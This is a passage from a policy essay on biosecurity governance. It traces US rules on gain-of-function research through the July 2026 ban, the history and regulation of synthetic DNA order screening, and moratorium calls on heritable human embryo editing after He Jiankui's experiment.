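Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH then exempted. How strictly NIH applied the pause remains in dispute. Reason (2025) argues that the agency went on funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have maintained that those experiments fell outside the definition.

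### Review by referral

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review framework. If NIH thought a proposal was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it would refer the proposal to a department panel, which would weigh the risks and benefits and advise on whether to fund it.

Reason reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead unchanged. New flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier were among the first it approved, which the public learned from a journalist in 2019. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department's reviews generally considered the pathogen, the experiment and the precautions, but that the department did not always share key information about the reviews with the public.

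So few reviews could mean that scientists had given up dangerous projects, or that NIH was not referring them to the panel. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed outside review. The adoption rate is unknown because there is no count of the proposals that should have been referred.

Covid-19 brought pressure for stricter rules. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy on such research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it would send more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, though he regretted that the public would learn so little about individual projects. The policy still relied on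 funding agencies to identify the proposals that needed the toughest review.

This policy was never properly tested. The US government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) set 6 May 2025 as its effective date, and Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before.

### Suspensions under the 2025 order

The order required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. NIH responded in June with its *Implementation Update* (2025). According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would terminate projects run by foreign organizations in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Universities had until 30 June to review their work. The US Department of Agriculture said it had also stopped accepting applications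 for such research.

Forty NIH projects were still on hold after the replacement policy came out in July 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat with antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens themselves. These projects were very different from making bird flu airborne, though they may have had risks that their descriptions didn't reveal.

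Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed—with caution* reports that some researchers welcomed the order, but several experts thought its vague wording could halt useful studies that posed little danger. The replacement policy, which should have resolved the ambiguity, was due by September 2025 but arrived more than ten months late.

### The policy of July 2026

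The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror organisms)
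2. weakening the body's immune response to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming.

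Federal rules from 2012 already used nearly the same list of seven outcomes, but applied it to only 15 pathogens and toxins and required oversight instead of banning the work. The new policy covers any biological agent, as UCLA (2026) warned its researchers. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences. A list of pathogens can miss new dangers, but scientists can tell whether a microbe is on it.

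The policy also has a category for "potential" dangerous research, which experts would judge to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of leading to one of the outcomes. The government may fund this work only after an independent board has reviewed it to make sure it won't become the prohibited kind.

Suppose a university scientist asks NIH for money to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic. Doctors would like to know this before the drug is widely used. The experiment deliberately seeks the third outcome, so the scientist has to judge whether a resistant strain could do serious harm to society. The project is ineligible if the strain clearly could. If it clearly could not, the scientist attests to this in writing and applies as usual.

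In this case the scientist isn't sure, and declares the project potentially dangerous. An institutional review group of at least five experts, which may include members of the university's biosafety committee, helps write a first analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies the application. If NIH wants to fund the study, the scientist and the review group prepare a full assessment and a plan for avoiding prohibited results, perhaps by using a weakened strain that can't survive outside the laboratory.

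NIH sends these documents to the independent board, whose members include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days. If the board is satisfied and NIH awards the grant, the university checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If the bacteria unexpectedly become more transmissible and the work may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell NIH within 24 hours.

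The rules are much looser if NIH isn't paying or the work involves no living microbe:

| How the scientist does the study | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| With a federal grant | Review if potentially dangerous; no funding if dangerous |
| With private money, at a university that receives federal life sciences funds | The university must identify the work and report it to its main federal funder each year |
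| At a company with no federal funds | Nothing, though the policy strongly encourages equivalent oversight and says that refusing may affect future funding |
| Purely on a computer | No ban, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern |

The policy covers a computer-designed microbe once somebody proposes to make it with federal funds. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will also convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. The administration says it would need a new law to ban privately funded experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would create an independent federal reviewer or ban federal funding.

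### Audits and a five-year penalty

The tuberculosis researcher could avoid most of this paperwork by attesting that the project isn't dangerous. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of these attestations each year. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from people who obtain its money by deceit.

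The decision rule from the first section shows how strongly this could influence universities. Suppose a scientist is 90 percent sure that a project falls outside the rules and attests to that. If the board audits a quarter of attestations, the chance that it audits this one and disagrees is 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percent. For a laboratory with $500,000 a year in federal grants, a five-year ban would cost $2.5 million, so the expected loss is at most $62,500. But the policy also allows a scientist's violation to count against the employer. A university with $200 million a year at stake could lose $1 billion, for an expected loss of $25 million.

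Agencies would be unlikely to impose the maximum penalty on a whole university for an honest mistake, but its administrators have much more to lose than the scientist and little to gain from any one project. They may well refuse a borderline study that the scientist would risk, even if it is harmless, so severe penalties work best when people can tell in advance what would break the rule.

### When the policy takes effect

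The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the government released it on 28 July. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* says it would take effect in mid-November. That matches the policy's 120-day deadline, 17 November, for agencies to tell universities how to comply. Another passage gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, for their guidance. Universities also have until then to set up their review groups.

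NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the project suspensions will end only when agencies have issued their guidance and the independent board exists, so neither date guarantees that work can resume. In late November, a week after the earlier deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of new research rules, still showed no such guidance from NIH and advised institutions to keep watching for it. The funding ban is official policy, but the procedure for deciding what it covers was apparently not yet working.

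### Reactions to the ban

Lipsitch had spent more than a decade asking for tighter control, but he said the results of this policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" depending on how agencies apply it (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was harsher and thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

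Gronvall's point is a serious problem for the policy, because the policy penalises researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous results they did not expect. The 24-hour rule makes sense for a scientist who notices that a virus has started to spread between animals, but it is harder to apply to someone who sees an odd result and needs a month of further work to understand it.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful work. He welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop somebody from using the published results to make a weapon. Critics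 of the ferret experiments also doubted that any laboratory was safe enough for that work.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says that the policy replaces several complex and subjective ones with "a single, clear standard". ASPR also says that the policy does not prohibit essential vaccines and drugs and is not meant to obstruct basic research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya emphasised the policy's independent reviews and strong enforcement. He also argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be judging their own work.

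The main weakness of the 2017 framework was that it left referrals to the funding agency. Scientists still assess their own projects first, but agencies must now check those assessments and send the attestations on potentially dangerous work to a board, which can audit the negative ones. The board must also name its members and report on its recommendations every year, which partly addresses the GAO's complaint about secrecy.

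The claim that the policy is clear is much weaker. The policy bans projects with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and allows funding, after review, for those with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it gives no number or worked example for either term. Under the policy, dangerous research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", yet a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Agencies could fix much of this by publishing examples in their guidance.

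### Why virologists had no Asilomar

This field seemed to have most of the conditions that Loke thought favour self-governance. The danger was easy to imagine, few laboratories did the work, NIH paid for much of it, and regulation was a constant threat. But eminent scientists were split. In 2014 Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for limits on creating new pandemic pathogens. Fouchier, Kawaoka and other virologists soon supported a rival statement by Scientists for Science, a group that argued such research could be done safely and was essential.

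Several of the people who asked for a halt in 1974 would have to stop their own work, so other biologists could hardly accuse them of not understanding what they were asking for. Many of the leading critics of the flu experiments, by contrast, were epidemiologists and biosecurity experts, who could keep working under any rule they proposed. A permanent ban could end the career of a virologist whose laboratory focused on transmission. Leading journals had also rewarded the ferret experiments with publication, and Mounk and Lipsitch discussed how incentives in science may encourage risky work.

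The dispute was also harder to settle with evidence than the one over recombinant DNA. NIH scientists tested one of the fears about recombinant DNA by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and the mice stayed healthy. Nobody can ethically test whether a flu virus that spreads between ferrets also spreads between people. Even twenty years without an accident wouldn't settle the question, because supporters could credit the precautions and critics could reply that a rare disaster hasn't happened yet. The benefits are just as hard to demonstrate. Cloned bacteria were making human insulin within a few years of Asilomar, but a warning about a pandemic that never comes provides no comparable evidence of a benefit.

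Covid-19 made agreement even less likely. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, perhaps after scientists had altered it, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. Because NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a debate about future experiments became an argument about who was to blame for millions of deaths. Virologists who defended their research could seem to be defending themselves, but accepting stricter rules could look like an admission of guilt.

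The argument then followed party lines. On 29 July 2026, the day after the new policy came out, Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious disease institute for decades, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee and repeatedly invoked his constitutional right not to answer, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Rand Paul, the chairman, brought up Fouchier's ferret experiments. Gounder's *Fauci hearing fact-check* (2026) counts six rewritings of the definition of gain-of-function research in thirteen years, which made it easy for each side to accuse the other of misusing the term.

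In 1976 NIH could turn the scientists' recommendations into conditions on grants because most researchers and politicians trusted it to do so. Erwin Chargaff's complaint that the agency was regulating research it also funded had little effect then. Half a century later, the administration cited the same complaint as a reason to take reviews away from NIH, and many of the scientists who must now comply think the people writing the rules are hostile to their work.

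## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Executive Order 14292, which halted some gain-of-function research in May 2025, also called for stricter rules on buying synthetic DNA. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Screening means checking whether an ordered sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Some companies began screening voluntarily in the early 2000s, and two groups of companies wrote competing codes in 2009. From October 2027, scientists with US federal life sciences grants will have to buy only from suppliers that use government-verified screening.

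### What the companies sell and what they check

A scientist who needs a gene can order it by entering its sequence on a company's website. The company builds the strand from chemical components, puts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and ships it. In *Double-Edged DNA*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker counted about 50 companies selling gene-length DNA in 2010, mostly in the United States, Germany and China. Some laboratories now make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesizer.

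DNA synthesis helps researchers develop vaccines, but it also lets them obtain a virus's genes without a sample of the virus. Scientists built poliovirus from scratch in 2002 and the 1918 flu virus in 2005. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) credits this episode with drawing attention to screening. A segment like that is generally harmless by itself, and only a skilled person could make use of it.

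*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes two parts of screening. Software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and the company verifies who the customer is. If the software flags the order, staff look into what the sequence does and why the customer wants it. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered about 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, from Blue Heron Biotechnology in Washington State. The company reviewed the order, which was presumably for vaccine work, concluded that it was legitimate and filled it.

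By 2010 Blue Heron's system had flagged many sequences from pathogens but had never identified a customer with malicious intent. Screening may have deterred such customers, or there may have been none. The company's records don't show which explanation is right, so it is hard to show a sceptical competitor that screening is worth paying for.

### Two codes in one month

At first Blue Heron checked only its customers, but it added sequence screening after the anthrax letters of 2001. Other companies followed, though their methods varied and a few refused to screen. In 2006 seven firms formed a consortium to harmonise their practices, and by October 2007 they had worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

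Five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which began drafting a code of conduct in 2008. Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a cheaper system that would check orders automatically against a frequently updated list of sequences linked to virulence, without review by human experts. Other companies objected that this was weaker than their existing screening, and the two firms backed down by September.

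The IASB finished its code that November at a workshop in Massachusetts. The code required a human expert to assess every match the software found. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that the code mostly reflected what had already become common practice. Blue Heron and GENEART still declined to sign, because the code left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

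Two weeks later those two firms joined DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which had its own screening protocol. IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the five members' share of world capacity at about 80 percent. Loke attributes a similar share to four firms. Tucker found the two standards nearly identical in substance. The main difference was that any interested firm could help write the IASB code, whereas the largest suppliers had written the IGSC protocol in secret. Smaller firms worried they would have no say in later changes.

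Customers gave companies a commercial reason to sign up. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to screen, and the IASB planned a seal of approval that members could show to buyers. The IASB expected large customers to want more than a seal, so it also planned yearly certification and considered testing members with fake orders. Customer pressure probably helped spread screening, but AstraZeneca is the only buyer Tucker names, and Blue Heron had started screening for its own reasons years earlier. A drug company receives the same DNA whether or not its supplier screens, so it has little direct interest in checking how well the screening works.

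### Why the government asked for less

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended that the US government require companies to screen orders. The White House set up a working group the following June, and the group chose voluntary guidelines instead. Officials feared that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. They also thought the technology was changing too fast for fixed regulations.

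The government's draft guidelines came out on 27 November 2009, days after the industry codes, and were less demanding. Under the draft, companies would flag an order only if it most closely matched a pathogen or toxin on the official list of "select agents", which American law already controlled. The industry codes covered a wider range of dangerous organisms. The government's narrower aim was to stop people from getting around its existing controls on select agents.

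At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that a weak official standard could weaken the industry's own standards, because companies that preferred fast and cheap screening would adopt the government's method and others would follow to stay competitive. The government's final guidance appeared that October and remained voluntary. The health department did not replace it until 2023.

### How many companies screen

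The IGSC has since admitted many more members, including large Chinese firms such as BGI. Yet an undated description on SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* page says it has "grown to represent approximately 80%" of world capacity, the same share the five founders claimed. Its members' combined capacity may have grown only as fast as the rest of the industry's, or the figure may be a rough estimate that nobody has updated.

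Counting companies gives a much lower number. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a worldwide survey in which only 69 of more than 700 known providers, less than 10 percent, had screening that an outsider could identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Both figures could be right if a few large firms make most of the world's synthetic DNA. But a low share of companies matters more here than for most safety norms because a customer turned away by one company can try another, a weakness shared by the withholding of fission papers.

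Little is known about the companies outside the consortium. For *Screening State of Play*, researchers contacted 56 providers and other organisations, and only 18 answered their questions. Fourteen of these were IGSC members and another was the IGSC itself. In separate interviews across 15 African countries, scientists reported that the providers they used did little or no screening.

Membership is also a poor guide to how well a company screens. Zakaria and colleagues describe a red-team test, in which researchers placed orders to see whether companies would catch them. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped DNA that they should have questioned, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested (92 percent) and 24 of the 25 other companies (96 percent). A single test can't show how companies would handle every kind of dangerous order, and the firms may have improved since. Still, it is the best available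 evidence of what they do, and they performed far worse than their stated policies would suggest.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which companies are lax. That secrecy makes an adoption rate harder to publish than in medicine, where campaigners can name every trial sponsor with missing results.

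### From code to condition

In April 2024 the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal funding in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from companies that followed the framework. The government did not test the companies' screening and relied mainly on their own statements that they complied.

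President Trump revoked the order behind the framework in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the first stage. Nine days after that date, Executive Order 14292 required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. No replacement had appeared more than 400 days later, when Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to ask whether one existed (Ossoff (2026)).

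The White House finally issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, and federally funded scientists must buy from it. To get on the list, a supplier must:

- send its orders through screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
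- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years

Much of this came from the industry. The 2009 IGSC protocol already required companies to keep records for eight years, and companies had been able to report suspicious orders to the FBI since 2007. The verification and the penalties are new. NIST will test both screening systems and suppliers, as the IASB once considered doing itself. Benchtop machines will generally have to refuse any job that a verified system has not approved. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university, as under the July policy on gain-of-function research.

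Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). But Endy was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but found some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall, who had criticised the July policy, considered screening necessary but also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

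The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. Executive Order 14292 had called for rules that covered them too. The table shows how far other measures went in late 2026.

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded scientists | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
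| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Private suppliers too, whoever their customers are | Before Congress |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary | In use |
| EU Biotech Act | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |

The EU proposal has the largest stated penalty, up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen orders. Both American bills will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass them.

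### Who pays for screening

To screen orders, a company has to pay for software and expert staff, and screening sometimes delays deliveries. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner, while benefiting as much as anyone else if screening prevents an attack. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem.

Tucker argued in 2010 that companies had little reason to skip screening. It cost little compared with the rest of the business, so a company could not undercut its rivals by giving it up. Only about 1 percent of the market involved sequences from pathogens, too little to support a company that relied on suspicious orders. Large customers could also take their business away from a company that didn't screen. But Tucker also reported that the two biggest suppliers had tried to remove human experts from the process partly to save money, which weakens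 the argument. The new US policy also says that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

Customers who insist on screening can solve the problem only if they buy enough. Suppose a company fills 10,000 orders a year at a profit of $20 each, and screening would cost $5 an order, or $50,000 in total. If those customers place 2,000 of the orders, refusing to screen loses the company $40,000 in profit, which is less than screening would cost, so it refuses. If they place 3,000, refusing would lose it $60,000, so it screens. A purchasing rule for federal grantees could therefore lead a company that sells mainly to universities to screen every order, but have no effect on one that sells only to private buyers.

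The calculation assumes that a company screens either every order or none. If it could screen only the 3,000 orders from customers who insist on screening, it would pay $15,000, keep those customers and leave the other 7,000 orders unchecked. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that some suppliers may screen all their customers but that nothing requires them to screen private ones.

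A law covering every sale would remove this choice, and many of the companies want one. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier asks for national standards and real consequences for firms that ignore them. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Biologists lobbied against legislation on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but they weren't losing customers to careless competitors. DNA companies that already screen would lose little from a legal requirement, and their cheaper rivals would have to pay the same cost.

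The large firms' proposals are worth examining closely because a big company can spread the cost of compliance over many more orders, so an expensive rule could drive out small competitors that are willing to screen. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that uniform standards need not drive them out if small firms have cheap screening tools and the rules allow for different kinds of business. Outside screening services would also help, since a small firm could pay for each check instead of employing its own experts. These seem like good answers, provided that NIST verifies enough services for them to compete on price.

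National laws still leave foreign suppliers free to sell elsewhere without screening. Mehta and Hopkins think access to the American market could achieve much of what a treaty would, because American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases and a foreign company would have to screen to sell to them. This should work on large exporters and may help explain why Chinese firms have already joined the IGSC, but it gives a small company with only local customers no reason to start screening.

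## Calls for a moratorium: edited human embryos and mirror life

DNA companies began screening orders only after customers could buy a virus's genes. Biologists have twice tried to establish a norm earlier, by publishing statements against something before anyone was known to have done it. In 2015 they said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. Three years later a scientist in China announced that he had done it. In 2024 another group argued that nobody should create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has created it, and the US government now refuses to fund attempts.

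No gatekeeper enforces a statement, so its signers can't withhold anything from a scientist who ignores it. But scientists can learn from it what their colleagues expect of them, and in Bicchieri's account those expectations are part of what makes a norm.

### The wording of 2015 and 2017

Changes to an embryo's DNA pass to the resulting child and to that child's descendants, so biologists call this germline or heritable editing. Somatic editing alters other cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made both kinds of editing much easier after 2012. In March 2015, one group of scientists called in *Nature* for a voluntary halt to editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. Another group, which included Paul Berg and David Baltimore from the Asilomar meeting, discouraged only attempts to produce a child from an edited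 embryo.

That December, American, British and Chinese academies held the first international summit on human gene editing. Its organising committee declared it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee didn't say whose consensus it meant, how broad it had to be or who would decide whether it existed.

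In 2017 a report from the US national academies made the position less clear. It said that clinical trials might be permitted after much more research, for serious diseases and where parents had no reasonable alternative. It asked for continuing public input but no longer made consensus a condition, and it acknowledged that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were vague. Readers could take these conditions as reasons to wait or as requirements to meet, depending on how eager they were to start. He Jiankui reportedly saw the report as permission.

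### He Jiankui and the people he told

He Jiankui, who worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, used CRISPR on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. The fathers in his study had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing sperm, so the experiment did not meet the 2017 criteria, even read generously.

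News of He Jiankui's experiment broke in late November 2018, as scientists arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit on human genome editing. David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organise the summit, describe the events in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). They had invited He to speak without knowing about the experiment, and they decided to let him present it. More than a million people watched online. Baltimore then told the audience that the experiment was irresponsible and that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

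Other scientists had known more than the organisers. In April 2018, He Jiankui told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised his company, about a pregnancy. Mello disapproved and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser until after the news came out. Three Stanford researchers had heard about He's plans, and one, Matthew Porteus, told him firmly not to go ahead. Stanford later cleared all three of misconduct. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, told a reporter that he was present when some participants gave consent, though his lawyers denied that he had done research on people.

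Those who objected followed the norm themselves, but none of them stopped the experiment. The 2015 statement described what scientists should not do, but not how to deal with a colleague who planned to do it. Anyone who wanted to report He on the basis of a private conversation would have had to work out which Chinese authority to approach.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. A Chinese ministry had barred pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003, but its rule carried no criminal penalty of its own. China then changed its law, as Foong (2025) notes in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Since March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has been a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison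 for the worst cases. He Jiankui has served his sentence and returned to gene-editing research without government support.

### What the summit statements achieved

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge claimed only modest benefits for the summit statements. The 2015 statement did not stop He, but it gave the organisers an agreed standard by which to judge him when they had very little time to respond. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts to produce edited children, but they noted that nobody can monitor the whole world and were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

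Their reluctance seems justified. Many countries had laws against the practice, the technique was unreliable, and after 2019 any scientist considering it knew that He Jiankui had gone to prison. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, describes scientists who privately want a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so. If that is common, some of the apparent agreement comes from fear of colleagues' disapproval, and in Granovetter's model that agreement could disappear quickly once a few respected people spoke up.

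The organisers also kept revising their position. In 2018 they condemned He's experiment and, in the same statement, said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. At the third summit, in 2023, they called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". A reader of these texts could reasonably conclude that it would eventually be permitted, although scientists should update their advice as evidence changes.

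In March 2019, specialists from seven countries sought a firmer commitment by calling in *Nature* for a global moratorium, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Countries would agree not to allow pregnancies from edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly supported the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that researchers disagreed about it.

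### Ten more years, and the companies that may not wait

Three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists measures that would help enforce it: stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for people who break the moratorium, and restricted access to equipment and materials. BioNews points out that the call has no legal force.

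Most members of these organisations would give up very little under a moratorium, because they develop somatic treatments. The alliance warned that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. Its chairman had been the lead author of the 2015 call in *Nature* while running a company that developed somatic gene editing. The moratorium therefore protects their business as well as future children, though this doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

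The people with something to lose from a moratorium on editing human embryos are mostly in newer companies. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR about Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, a company that wanted to edit embryos to prevent genetic disease. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, advertised the prospect of taller and smarter children. Both had closed by April 2026 because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which was testing its technology on cells in New York when Stein (2026) profiled it in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. A fourth company, Preventive, has funding from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

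The three organisations repeated their call in November 2025 because of such companies. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they rejected the argument that editing should go ahead because "the technology is ready".

The technology is improving, though. Early CRISPR methods cut both strands of DNA, and the cell sometimes repaired the cut badly or lost a whole chromosome. Base editing changes single letters without cutting both strands. A Columbia University team reported in June 2026 that it could edit human embryos this way without introducing chromosomal abnormalities (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). Lovell-Badge recently said of the technology's safety that "it's definitely getting there" (quoted in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*,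 2026).

A harder problem is that editing may work in only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If one cell in ten carries a harmful mistake and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look normal is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Better editing would make mistakes rarer, but a small sample still couldn't show that an embryo had none.

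Few families need embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. The numbers are higher elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples are in this position because of sickle cell disease. A company that depends on wealthy customers might therefore need to sell something besides disease prevention. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, the biotech founder Max Berry argued that germline modification was useful only for enhancement.

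In the United States, the main obstacle is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving edited embryos. Privately funded laboratory work remains legal, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Jewish World Review. Congress could end the restriction by leaving the rider out, and Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change it. Tie has also suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which generally give patients access to experimental treatments, to get around federal limits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

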